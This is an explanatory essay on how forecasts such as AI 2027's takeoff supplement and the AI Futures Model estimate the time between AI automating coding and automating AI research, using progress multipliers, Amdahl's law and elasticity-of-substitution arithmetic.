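# How forecasting models treat the gap between automated coding and automated AI research

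## What separates automated coding from automated research?

An AI laboratory can improve its models by training them with more computing power, or "compute", or by finding better algorithms and data, which get more capability from the same compute. It finds these mostly by running experiments, and every experiment needs code. AI systems are writing a growing share of that code, so forecasters have begun to model when AI will write all of a laboratory's code, and how much later it will be able to do the rest of the research, especially choosing which experiments to run.

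Fully automated research could follow fully automated coding within months or only after many years. The length of that gap determines how much warning automated coding would give before AI also replaces human researchers. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, puts the gap at about four months. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has since replaced that forecast, and its median path from automated coding to superintelligence is slower than the earlier one.

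### One turn of the research cycle

A researcher might suspect that a language model could ignore most of the earlier text when it predicts the next word, and so train with less computation and perform just as well. Somebody first has to decide that this idea should get computing power ahead of the laboratory's dozens of others. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work and classed this kind of high-level planning as hard to automate, because it requires deep reasoning and new ideas. It takes up little of a researcher's day, but a project's productivity depends on it.

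The researcher next designs the experiment, deciding how small a model can be and still produce reliable results, what to compare it with, and what result would count as success. Owen's interviewees disagreed about how formulaic this detailed planning is. People already delegate some of it, as when a student carries out an adviser's idea.

The next step is writing and debugging the code, and a perfect coder would do all of this work. It could also submit the training job, monitor it and restart it after a hardware fault, but the training would still occupy chips for hours or days.

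Finally, somebody has to interpret the result. If the new model costs 10% less to train, that could be a real gain, chance, or the result of a bug in the comparison model. Even a real gain might vanish in a much larger model. Owen put this analysis among the hardest tasks to automate, alongside high-level planning. The conclusion informs which idea to test next.

A perfect coder would automate coding, debugging and the labour of running experiments, plus some of the design. People would still have to choose ideas, interpret results and wait for chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the work in nearly the same way. They call coding, running and monitoring experiments "experiment implementation", and they call choosing ideas and interpreting results "experiment selection". In their main scenario, elite human scientists still direct large teams of AI agents after an AI masters implementation.

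The line between automated coding and automated research is blurry, since research cycles nest inside one another. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's sketch of a typical month, teams debug an idea on tiny models, test the better versions on small models and scale up only those that still work, making judgement calls at every stage. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it with little or no human involvement). It splits a task wherever AI might automate the parts at very different times, and it divides tasks that call for judgement more finely because people disagree most about those. On this view, the gap is a long list of tasks that could be automated in almost any order.

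### Research taste

Forecasters call skill at the remaining steps *research taste*. It includes choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe it as roughly how fast someone learns from experiments. If two teams have the same chips and equally good code, the one with more research taste makes more progress per experiment.

Taste matters so much because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will work. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a commentary on AI 2027, notes that researchers have plenty of ideas for training better models and that practitioners compare sorting them to alchemy. Some people at the big laboratories are known to be better at it than others. Taste is also harder to check than code, which either passes its tests or doesn't, and this is one reason to expect AI to master coding first.

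Coding and research taste may be the same ability at different scales rather than separate skills. If so, a system that could handle a year-long software project would already have much of the judgement that research needs. Kokotajlo and Lifland find this plausible enough to give a 15% chance that the first AI to pass their coding milestone can already do all or nearly all of AI research.

### Three milestones, two sets of definitions

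AI 2027's coding milestone is the *superhuman coder* (SC), and its research milestone is the *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR). The AI Futures Model uses the name SAR for a milestone with different requirements, and its coding milestone, the *automated coder* (AC), is weaker than SC.

| Milestone | What the AI must do | Speed | Number of copies | Share of the laboratory's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
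| SC (AI 2027) | Coding tasks in AI research, as well as the best coder | 30 times the best coder | 30 times the number of human researchers | 5% |
| SAR (AI 2027) | All of AI research, as well as the best researcher | 30 times the best researcher | 30 times the number of human researchers | 5% |
| AC (AI Futures Model) | Replace the entire coding staff | No requirement | No requirement | 5% |
| SAR (AI Futures Model) | Match the taste of a staff made up of top researchers, and also qualify as an AC | No requirement | No requirement | 1% for research taste, 5% for coding |

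In AI 2027's definitions, speed means how fast an AI finishes tasks, not counting time spent waiting for experiments. A superhuman coder (SC) does in one day a coding job that takes the best human coder 30 days. An AI could therefore meet the definition while the laboratory as a whole moved far less than 30 times faster.

The AI Futures Project counts ACs as able to "replace" human coders if, in a present-day laboratory, ACs on their own would be as productive as the human coders would be without any AI. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expresses the same idea by saying that the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could have that preference even if its engineers were still worth employing.

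These differences change what "the gap" measures. In AI 2027, the gap starts when a laboratory already has an enormous supply of very fast coding labour, and ends when research labour is equally fast and plentiful. In the AI Futures Model, it starts earlier, when an AI only matches the coding staff, and part of it may pass while coding automation is still improving. The earlier start lengthens the gap, but the endpoint is also easier to reach, which shortens it. Four months in one model and two years in the other would therefore not be estimates of the same interval.

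Neither gap can be negative, because both definitions of a SAR include the ability to automate coding. An AI with excellent research taste that coded badly would not count as a SAR, however much it sped up research.

### What the models count

The *progress multiplier*, which the AI Futures Project now calls uplift, compares the pace of software improvement with and without AI help. If a laboratory with AI makes as much progress in one week as it would otherwise make in five, its multiplier is 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland hold compute almost fixed in this comparison, so the multiplier excludes gains from buying more chips. They estimate that growth in training compute drives about half of current AI progress, so a very large software multiplier would speed up overall AI progress by only about half as much.

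*Software efficiency* is how much capability a laboratory's algorithms and data extract from a given amount of compute. If new methods let a laboratory match last year's model with a third of the compute, its software efficiency has tripled. *Effective compute* is software efficiency multiplied by training compute. A laboratory that triples its software efficiency and doubles its training compute has six times the effective compute, so its new model is as good as one trained with the old methods on six times the compute.

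The AI Futures Model uses effective compute as its scale of capability, and each milestone has to be placed at a point on that scale. AI Futures Project explained in August 2026 that, in the original version, the forecasters placed the Automated Coder (AC) milestone using time horizons. A time horizon, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of coding task, in human working time, that an AI can complete.

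### From faster code to faster research

The simplest account of how coding speed carries over to research is *Amdahl's law*, which comes from computer engineering. If coding takes a share c of the work and AI makes it g times faster, while everything else stays as slow as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − c) + c/g).

If coding is half the work and the coding speedup g grows without limit, coding time shrinks towards zero and research approaches twice its original speed. Second Thoughts applies the same arithmetic to AI 2027's estimate that a superhuman coder (SC) would multiply the pace of software progress by 5. Eliminating 80% of the work would give that factor if progress depended only on labour. Because it also depends on compute and data, the AI would have to automate much more than 80% of the work or help in some other way, such as by having better research taste than the experts.

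Kokotajlo and Lifland reject the objection that Amdahl's law puts a hard ceiling on research speedups. They imagine an AI that cannot speed up implementation but has superhuman taste in choosing experiments. Implementation still takes half the researchers' time, yet the experiments are so much better chosen that progress more than doubles. They are right that Amdahl's law limits only how fast a laboratory can get through a fixed list of tasks, and that taste changes the list. But the gain in their example comes from taste, so the objection still largely applies to an AI that only codes. Such an AI can also improve the remaining work, for instance by catching a bug before it wastes a week of chip time.

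Amdahl's law assumes that code cannot stand in for anything else. The *constant-elasticity production function*, usually called CES, makes that assumption adjustable. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who was giving his own view and not the organisation's, writes research output Y as

Y = [c·K^ρ + (1 − c)·N^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where K is the amount of code and N the amount of everything else. The number σ is the *elasticity of substitution*: how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0 the inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra code is useless without more of the rest. As σ rises, code becomes a better and better substitute. If researchers divide their time sensibly, making coding g times faster multiplies their output by

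[c·g^(σ−1) + (1 − c)]^(1/(σ−1)).

At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law again. As σ approaches 1 it becomes the *Cobb-Douglas* function, in which the overall speed-up is g^c. If coding is half the work, an eightfold gain in coding speed then gives an overall speed-up of the square root of 8, about 2.8. Other values of σ give the following.

| Elasticity σ | Speed-up if coding is 8 times faster | Speed-up if coding is infinitely fast |
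|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.8 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.5 | No limit |

Amdahl's law and Cobb-Douglas give fairly similar results at an eightfold gain, but completely different ones at the extreme gains where an SC would operate. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* argues that, for the economy as a whole, assuming Cobb-Douglas rules out in advance the possibility that tasks only humans can do will hold back output. A forecaster who chooses Cobb-Douglas for convenience is therefore assuming much of the answer.

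Kwa also uses the formula to estimate σ from reported coding output. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If σ were 0 and coding had been half the work, sensible researchers would never have written more than twice the old amount, because the rest of the work could not have kept up with more code. Kwa concludes that σ is probably at least 0.5. The evidence is thin, and the estimate assumes that a new line of code is worth about as much as an old one. Kwa somewhat doubts this assumption, because AI code may be wordier and people now generate code they would never have bothered to write by hand.

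The same function can describe how far labour replaces compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fit it to data on research compute and labour at four AI laboratories.

All of this concerns the pace of research at one moment. Over time a further effect sets in, because the easy discoveries come first. The AI Futures Model represents it with a growth law that goes back to the economist Charles Jones:

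rate of change of S = R × S^(1−β).

Here S is software efficiency, R is research effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If research effort stays constant, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^β times as long as the one before. With β = 1, if the first doubling takes a year, the next takes two years and the one after that four. To keep doubling efficiency every year in this case, the laboratory would have to double its research effort every year as well.

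Under this law, a one-off boost from automated coding raises the growth rate of software efficiency only temporarily. Doubling research effort doubles the growth rate at first, but the laboratory then reaches the harder ideas sooner and growth slows again. The AI Futures Project found that its earlier timelines model had implicitly treated a permanent twofold uplift as a permanent doubling of the growth rate. Correcting this is one reason its newer forecasts gave later dates for the SC.

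Research effort can grow, because better software makes better AI researchers, who add to the effort that produces the next improvement. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), an economic analysis of this feedback loop, finds that automating research can offset the diminishing returns to ideas. In the AI Futures Model, taste is the part of the loop with the most room to grow, since further gains in coding matter less and less once experiment compute runs short. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), also by Kwa, does not treat taste and software engineering as separate skills. Kwa therefore reads it as a forecast of when an AC or a SAR arrives. He warns that progress after the SAR could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

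## How does AI 2027 get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher in four months?

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would take to turn a superhuman coder (SC) into a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) without help from AI, then divide that time by how much AI would speed up the work. Their central estimates are four years of human work and a speedup that rises from 5 to 25 times as the AI improves, which gives a gap of just under five months. They also give a 15% chance that the gap is zero, which lowers the median to about four months.

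The AI 2027 takeoff forecast assumes that a laboratory reaches the superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the scenario. Its median date for the superhuman AI researcher is then July 2027, with an 80% interval from March 2027 to March 2028. It also assumes that the laboratory gets no extra computing power during this step, so every gain has to come from better software. This omits very little growth in computing power over four months, but a laboratory that needed two years would in reality have many more chips by the end.

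### The years humans would need

The human-only estimate is how long a laboratory that has just built an SC would need to build a SAR if nobody could use the SC for research. The laboratory would have the same human researchers and hardware, and no training run could use more computation than the SC's did.

Kokotajlo and Lifland think the answer depends on what the SC lacks, so they split it into cases.

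| What separates the SC from a SAR | Probability | Human-only time (median) | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 years | n/a |
| Skills that the laboratory can train with no more compute than the SC took | 25% | 2 years | 1 to 4 years |
| Skills that need more compute to train | 30% | About 5 years | 2 to 15 years |
| A scientific obstacle | 30% | About 5 years | 2 to 15 years |
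| **Summary distribution** | 15% at zero, 85% above it | 4 years, if not zero | 1.5 to 10 years, if not zero |

AI 2027 gives two ways the gap could be zero. Skill at coding might carry over to research without further training. Or great engineers and great scientists might share habits of planning and noticing when they are stuck, and differ only in what they know. AI 2027 also cites Moravec's paradox, that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. If nobody can predict which skills will be hard for AI, coding could be the last skill AI masters.

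In the two middle cases, the SC never practised the right things. The laboratory would have to build new training environments, which are sets of tasks with a way to score the AI's attempts. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest asking the AI to manage a team of SCs that replicates a published paper, or to predict the result of an experiment before it runs. They also suggest that an AI whose training data stopped six months ago could try to predict the most promising breakthroughs since then. Scoring such tasks reliably may be very hard, but they hope whatever method worked for the SC will work again with some tinkering.

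If training on the new environments takes no more compute than training on the old ones, the only work is designing, building and testing them, and two years seems enough. But it might take far more compute. An SC could perhaps learn from medium-sized coding projects that would take a person months, while a SAR might need practice running large teams on projects that last for years. On fixed hardware, the researchers could do this training only after finding more efficient algorithms, hence the longer estimate.

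In the last case, the problem is the learning method. Perhaps an algorithm that needs enormous numbers of examples is good enough for engineering but not for science, which requires learning from a handful of results. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that people would take years, but not decades, to overcome such a limit. As a precedent, they cite what they count as a decade between AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and EfficientZero, which learns games from far less practice. This precedent is optimistic because a game-playing AI gets an exact score at the end of every game, and a research AI does not.

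The four-month estimate depends partly on the superhuman coder (SC) arriving as early as March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland reason that most obstacles big enough to prevent a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 would have prevented an SC that year as well, so an SC that arrives this early is evidence that the remaining obstacles are small. The same estimate can't simply be applied if the SC arrives in 2032, because coding might have taken that long due to large obstacles, some of which might still hold back the automation of research.

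The summary distribution in AI 2027 approximates the separate cases. Each case's range is *lognormal*, so the true value is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it. Mixing the three non-zero cases in the stated proportions gives a median of 3.9 years and an 80% interval of about 1.4 to 12.7 years. The summary therefore has about the right median, but its 90th percentile of 10 years is too low. The forecast later gives that same percentile as 20 years, which is inconsistent.

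### Why the coder's multiplier is only 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the speed, numbers and skill of superhuman coders would together make writing code about a hundred times faster. Research as a whole would speed up far less, because coding is only part of the research cycle. So they ask what a laboratory could do differently if writing code took almost no time, and estimate the gain from each change separately.

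| What changes | Estimated speedup | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory moves its compute flexibly to its best project | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| It runs smaller experiments where it can | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| It wastes less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| It runs fancier experiments that test more at once | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.28 |
| All the coders are copies and share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 | 0.89 |

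The largest gain comes from being able to concentrate compute on one team. Suppose a laboratory's best team has 20% of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that giving it all of the compute today would make it only about 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle or do something unimportant while the team wrote the code for its next experiment. That isn't enough to justify taking compute from the other teams. With a superhuman coder, the next experiment would be ready almost as soon as the last one ended. The team could then go about five times faster for a while, and the laboratory could use all its chips on whatever looked most valuable that week.

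SCs could also waste less compute by checking every experiment for bugs before it starts and monitoring it as it runs. In today's laboratories, even medium-sized experiments often run overnight with nobody watching. If an experiment had clearly failed by 2 a.m., an SC could stop it then and free the chips.

The midpoints in the table are geometric means, the square root of the low end times the high end. Multiplying them gives

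2.12 × 1.55 × 1.55 × 1.28 × 0.89 ≈ 5.8,

which is the figure Kokotajlo and Lifland report, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. That interval comes out exactly if one treats each range as a 90% interval and the errors as independent. But the errors are probably not independent. Most of the factors concern how much more a laboratory can squeeze out of the same chips, so someone who is too optimistic about one is likely to be too optimistic about the others. If every factor sat at its low end, the multiplier would be 1.9, and if every factor sat at its high end it would be 18. The gains may also overlap. A laboratory that has already shrunk its experiments has less to save by stopping them early.

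Kokotajlo and Lifland round the result down to 5 and call it just a guess. The figure could be higher, because SCs might build richer training environments, which would make the next model smarter without any new scientific insight. SCs might also help to choose experiments, which the list leaves out. How much they would help is unclear even within AI 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland project that the first SC will have research taste at about the 25th percentile of the leading laboratory's researchers, while Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) expect at least the 50th in *Timelines Forecast*, another supplement to the scenario. The figure could also be lower, because the time people spend thinking and planning might become a bottleneck sooner than expected. And when Kokotajlo and Lifland extended the same list to the SAR, they got a number they did not believe.

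### Three routes to 25

With a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), people no longer have to choose the experiments. AI 2027's fictional leading laboratory has computing power equal to about 10 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that 5% of it would run 200,000 copies of the SAR, a workforce equal to 50,000 researchers who each finish tasks 30 times faster than the best human. They estimate the effect on progress in three ways.

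| Basis of the estimate | Multiplier | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up separate gains, as for the SC | 417 | 130 to 1,900 |
| Polls about compute, adjusted step by step | 26 | 8 to 139 |
| Interviews about a fully automated laboratory | 24 | 5 to 112 |
| **Adopted value** | 25 | none given |

One estimate combines separate gains by multiplying the SC's multiplier by seven more factors. Some of these are further rounds of the SC's gains, such as even smaller experiments and even more flexible priorities. Two new factors represent better taste, one from having so many researchers think about each decision (2 to 8 times) and the other from each researcher being so good (1.5 to 5 times). The penalty for copies sharing blind spots is now larger, a factor of 0.3 to 1. The seven midpoints multiply to about 74, and the SC's multiplier brings the total into the hundreds. Kokotajlo and Lifland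 discard the result because it "feels too high" and because they trust the two other estimates more.

That reason looks weak by itself, but Kokotajlo and Lifland also have some evidence that lists of this kind exaggerate. The researchers whose interviews supplied the 24 also estimated individual gains, such as the gain from debugging experiments before running them. Multiplied together, those estimates averaged 14, while the same people's direct estimates of the whole speedup averaged about 5. This casts doubt on the SC's multiplier of 5, which comes from the same kind of list that Kokotajlo and Lifland reject for the SAR. They concede that the problem points to a lower multiplier, but they keep 5.

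The estimate based on polls about compute starts from a simpler laboratory, in which every employee is replaced by a digital copy that works 30 times faster. The chips are no faster, so each copy has a thirtieth as much compute per hour of its own working time. The question is how much this would slow the laboratory's work.

Kokotajlo and Lifland used two informal polls. On Twitter, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times the compute. The median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times, towards the high end, though more than a third chose over twice as fast. On Slack, six AI safety researchers gave a median of 1.18 times. The Slack group also answered the more relevant question of how fast they would work with a tenth of the compute. Their median answer was 60% of their current speed, and answers ranged from 20% to no slowdown.

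Frontier laboratories probably depend on compute more than those six people did, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40%. They then assumed that each further cut in compute does the same proportional damage, which gives

0.4^(log 30 / log 10)

for a thirtyfold cut. They report this as 0.22, although it works out at 0.26. Thirty times the speed at 22% efficiency is about 7 times the progress, and the correct figure would make it nearly 8. The slip hardly matters next to the adjustment before it. With the 60% that the poll actually produced, the same step would give 14.

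From there they remove the simplifications one at a time. Having 30 times as many workers multiplies progress by about 3. Extra researchers can't make an experiment finish sooner, but they can put far more thought into its design, and they can pursue work that needs little compute, such as theory. Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher adds another factor of 2.5, which comes from a small survey comparing the best and the median researchers at AI companies. Finally, a workforce of near-identical copies loses the variety of a human one. Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" at this cost, and the midpoint of their range is about 0.49. The product is

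7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.49 ≈ 26.

AIs don't sleep, so a copy that works 30 times faster than a person does more than 30 times as much work in a day. Lifland would raise the 7 to about 10 for this reason, but Kokotajlo would keep it at 7.

**Interviews about a fully automated laboratory.** The remaining estimate uses Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine nearly the same scenario, in which every employee is replaced by 30 copies that think 30 times faster, while the supply of compute keeps growing at its recent rate. The interviewees thought that overall AI progress might be 2 to 20 times faster. Most of them named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that their laboratory already had a backlog of experiments waiting for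 chips, so more thinking would not help enormously.

Kokotajlo and Lifland take 5 as the typical answer. They double it because the copies would not speed up the half of current progress that comes from growth in training compute. They then multiply by the same factor of 2.5 for raising everyone to the standard of the best. The result is 25, and their simulation gives 24.

Forethought warns that the sample is small and biased. The interviewers found all five people through their professional networks, and they think the answers best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. However, interviewees considered how much sooner the laboratory would complete three, ten or thirty years' worth of normal progress, and their answers should be lower than the speedup on the first day, which is what the progress multiplier measures. If ten years of progress took only two, the laboratory would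 have had just two years of growth in compute to support it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland are surprised that their estimates from the polls and the interviews are almost the same, but this agreement should not reassure them much. Both estimates include the same factor of 2.5 from the same survey. More importantly, the agreement depends on applying the penalty for near-identical copies only to the poll-based estimate. The interviewees imagined copies of each existing employee, so their imaginary laboratory kept its human variety, which a workforce of SARs would lose. Applying the penalty to both estimates would lower the interview-based one to about 12, while applying it to neither would raise the poll-based one to about 52.

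### Working out the four months

Four years divided by 5 is nearly ten months, and divided by 25 is about two months. The answer lies between these because the AI improves along the way, and each improvement speeds up the rest of the work.

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the rise in the multiplier only as exponential. The calculation here is a reconstruction from that description. Suppose the multiplier grows by the same percentage with each equal portion of the human-only work. If a is the multiplier at the start, b the multiplier at the end and f the fraction of the work already done, the multiplier at any point is

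a × (b/a)^f.

Halfway from 5 to 25 it is about 11. Each small portion of human-only time takes that portion divided by the current multiplier. Adding up the portions over a total of H human-only years gives

calendar time = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a).

With H = 4, a = 5 and b = 25, this is

4 × (0.20 − 0.04) / 1.61 ≈ 0.40 years,

or 4.8 months. The average speedup over the step is therefore about 10. The first half of the work takes 3.3 months and the second half only 1.5. Applied to the separate cases, the formula gives about two and a half months where humans would need two years, and six months where they would need five.

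The published figures also include the 15% chance of no gap. Half of all outcomes fall below the median, and 15% of all outcomes are zero, so the median is the 41st percentile of the non-zero outcomes. That is 3.4 human-only years, or 0.34 calendar years. The same calculation gives an overall 90th percentile of 9.6 human-only years, or 0.96 calendar years. Kokotajlo and Lifland report 0.3 and 0.95 calendar years.

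The match is close enough to rule out at least one other reading of "exponential". If the multiplier grew by a fixed percentage per calendar month, the median would be 0.27 years and the 90th percentile 0.77, well short of the published value. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic explained that, in the equivalent step of their own forecast, they had meant the multiplier minus one to grow exponentially with progress, so that only the part due to AI would grow. Their code left out the subtraction, which moved their median date for the SC by about nine months. Subtracting one barely matters for the step from SC to SAR, where it changes the 4.8 months to 4.9. It mattered so much in their forecast because the multiplier there started close to 1.

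In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland responds to another objection to this arithmetic, based on the diminishing returns that had thrown off the earlier forecast of when the SC would arrive. He argues that the division is legitimate here because the human-only estimate assumes people start from the same point, with the same easy ideas already gone. That seems right, as long as the estimate includes the growing difficulty of the research. For this step, Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for that difficulty only through their intuition about the number of years.

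The smooth rise from 5 to 25 is harder to defend. It implies that an AI halfway to being a SAR already speeds up research elevenfold. That is plausible if the laboratory is adding missing skills one after another, but much less so if it faces a scientific obstacle, to which Kokotajlo and Lifland give 30%. People might work on such an obstacle for a long time with an SC that got no better at research, and see all the benefit only when somebody solved it. The multiplier would then stay at 5 almost to the end, and five years of human-only research would take a year instead of six months.

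A laboratory also has to train a new model, or at least train the old one further, before it benefits from a better algorithm. The formula doesn't include time for this. The AI Futures Project added this training step to its newer forecasting model in August 2026 and found that it made very fast takeoffs less likely.

### How firm the estimate is

The published range understates Kokotajlo and Lifland's uncertainty. Their simulation varies the human-only years but fixes the multipliers at 5 for the superhuman coder and 25 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they list as a limitation of the forecast. Their own interval for the coder's multiplier runs from 3.4 to 10, and the intervals for the researcher's are wider still. The 90th percentile of 0.95 years therefore reflects uncertainty about the human-only years but not about the multipliers.

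They also commissioned estimates of the same interval from four forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, who also assumed that the SC arrives in March 2027. Their combined median was 0.55 years, between six and seven months, with a range from zero to 2.1 years. The two medians are only about three months apart, a small difference given how little anyone knows. The upper ends differ more. Kokotajlo and Lifland give roughly a 10% chance that the step takes longer than a year, whereas the FutureSearch range extends past two years.

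In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) explain the company's doubts about the scenario as a whole. Real-world experiments can take weeks, months or years, and nobody can decide what to do next until the results arrive. Researchers also need to know a lot about their own organisation and colleagues to make sensible trade-offs. Schwarz and colleagues accept that AI 2027 takes these things into account, but suspect that it underestimates how much they would slow progress. Their argument supports a longer gap, but they don't estimate how much longer.

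In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which they defended by saying there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from. The warning applies more to the human-only years than to the multipliers. The multipliers start from what researchers said about their own work, though there were few researchers and the adjustments were large. The human-only years have no data behind them apart from the loose comparison with game-playing AI. In the AXRP interview Lifland calls them the biggest weakness of the method, because it is hard to know how to even ask anyone about them. Researchers can say how much a tenfold cut in compute would hurt, but to estimate the human-only years they would have to imagine having a superhuman coder they weren't allowed to use, which nobody has experienced.

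## How much can faster coding speed up research when experiments take compute and time?

AI 2027's multiplier of 5 assumes that a laboratory could get much more research out of the same chips if coding took almost no time. The online essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that the rest of the work would hold the laboratory back. Besides designing, running and analysing experiments, researchers collect and clean data, build evaluations, manage training runs and check models for safety, and the essay predicts that this list will grow as models become more complex. Some of these jobs will be harder to automate than others, and the hardest will limit how fast research can go.

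Under Amdahl's law, the larger the claimed speedup, the less of the work can continue at its old pace. Research can't go five times faster if more than 20% of the work isn't sped up. The limit is 4% for a 25-fold speedup and 0.05% for the 2,000-fold speedup that AI 2027 eventually reaches. In the discussion below the essay, the author imagines splitting AI research into 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly superhuman at 150 of them and moderately superhuman at another 40, but hardly helps with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can't go more than 100 times faster.

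The main critic in that discussion, whom the others call Ryan, replied that no such leftovers can exist once a laboratory has a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which by definition does the whole job as well as the best human and much faster. Ryan compared AI research with pure mathematics, which needs no experiments. With a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all running at a thousand times human speed, mathematics would surely advance more than a thousand times faster, even though mathematicians do many different kinds of work. So anything that holds back a laboratory full of SARs must be something other than labour, most obviously compute.

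Ryan also thinks that much better research taste and perfect implementation could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful. Ryan guesses that the best employee at an AI company gets about 10 times as much out of the compute as the median employee. An AI two such tenfold steps above the best employee would get 100 times as much out of it as the best employee does. This extrapolates far beyond any human researcher from a guessed tenfold difference. Ryan trusts the extrapolation because the gains from better researchers don't seem to tail off within the human range.

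The essay's author conceded that the argument from Amdahl's law had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. The two then agreed that their real disagreement was over how long people would need to get from a superhuman coder (SC) to a SAR, and perhaps over how large the SC's multiplier is. Ryan also thought AI 2027's multipliers were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long, which on balance implied a somewhat slower takeoff.

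Ryan's definitional reply works at the end of the gap, where AI can do everything, but not at the start, where a superhuman coder may still leave people to choose the ideas and interpret the results. Ryan accepted that the objection has some force there. Taste also accounts for much of the hundredfold gain, and the definition of a superhuman coder doesn't require any. The size of the multiplier one can defend for the coder alone depends on whether one assumes that good, plentiful code can greatly reduce the chip time and human judgement behind each discovery, or that each discovery needs a roughly fixed amount of both.

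Computer engineers had a similar argument about Amdahl's law. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on human effort in AI-assisted work, mentions *Gustafson's law* as the counterpoint. According to this law, people with a more powerful machine tend to take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. A laboratory with free coding would likewise run different experiments from today's, but it would still have to run them on the chips it has.

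### A hundred times the labour on the same chips

How far labour can replace compute is a question about the elasticity of substitution, σ. The formula that earlier combined code with other work can also combine research labour L with research compute K. If both equal 1 today and count equally, then

speed of research = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Suppose labour grows a hundredfold and compute stays at 1. Under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), research goes √100 = 10 times faster. If labour and compute are strong complements, with σ = 0.5 and so ρ = −1, the speed is

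1 / (½ + ½ × 0.01) ≈ 2.

The same increase in labour therefore gives a tenfold or a twofold speedup, depending on a number that nobody has measured well. The last column of the table shows how much labour a fivefold speedup would require.

| Elasticity σ | Speed with 100 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour | Labour needed for a speed of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | Impossible |
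| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 1,700 times |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 | 55 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 10 | No limit | 25 times |
| 2.58 | 35 | No limit | 11 times |

At σ = 0.5, the ceiling here is 2, compared with 4 in the earlier calculation for code. It is lower because a laboratory can't turn spare labour into chips, whereas researchers in the earlier calculation could stop coding and spend the time on other work. The equal weights on compute and labour are also an assumption. If progress currently depends more on compute than on labour, all the gains from extra labour are smaller.

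A superhuman coder does not multiply all research labour by 100, though. If coding takes half of researchers' time and the other half goes no faster, even instant coding only doubles their output. With fixed compute, doubling labour makes research 1.41 times faster under Cobb-Douglas and 1.33 times faster at σ = 0.5. The choice of σ makes little difference here, and both figures are far below 5. A multiplier of 5 therefore requires superhuman coders to save compute directly, as well as freeing up researchers' time. Most of the gains that AI 2027 lists for them, such as smaller experiments and fewer failed runs, do save compute.

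### What laboratory budgets reveal about σ

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. In their equation, σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. If compute can easily replace researchers, a laboratory will respond to the change in prices by buying so much more that compute takes up a larger share of its budget. If every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, the laboratory will buy hardly any more, and the share will fall.

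Compute got much cheaper in those years, and the laboratories' use of it grew even faster than its price fell. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 from 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 once they allow for guesswork in the data. At that value of σ, labour and compute would substitute easily for each other, and a hundredfold increase in labour would make research about 35 times faster.

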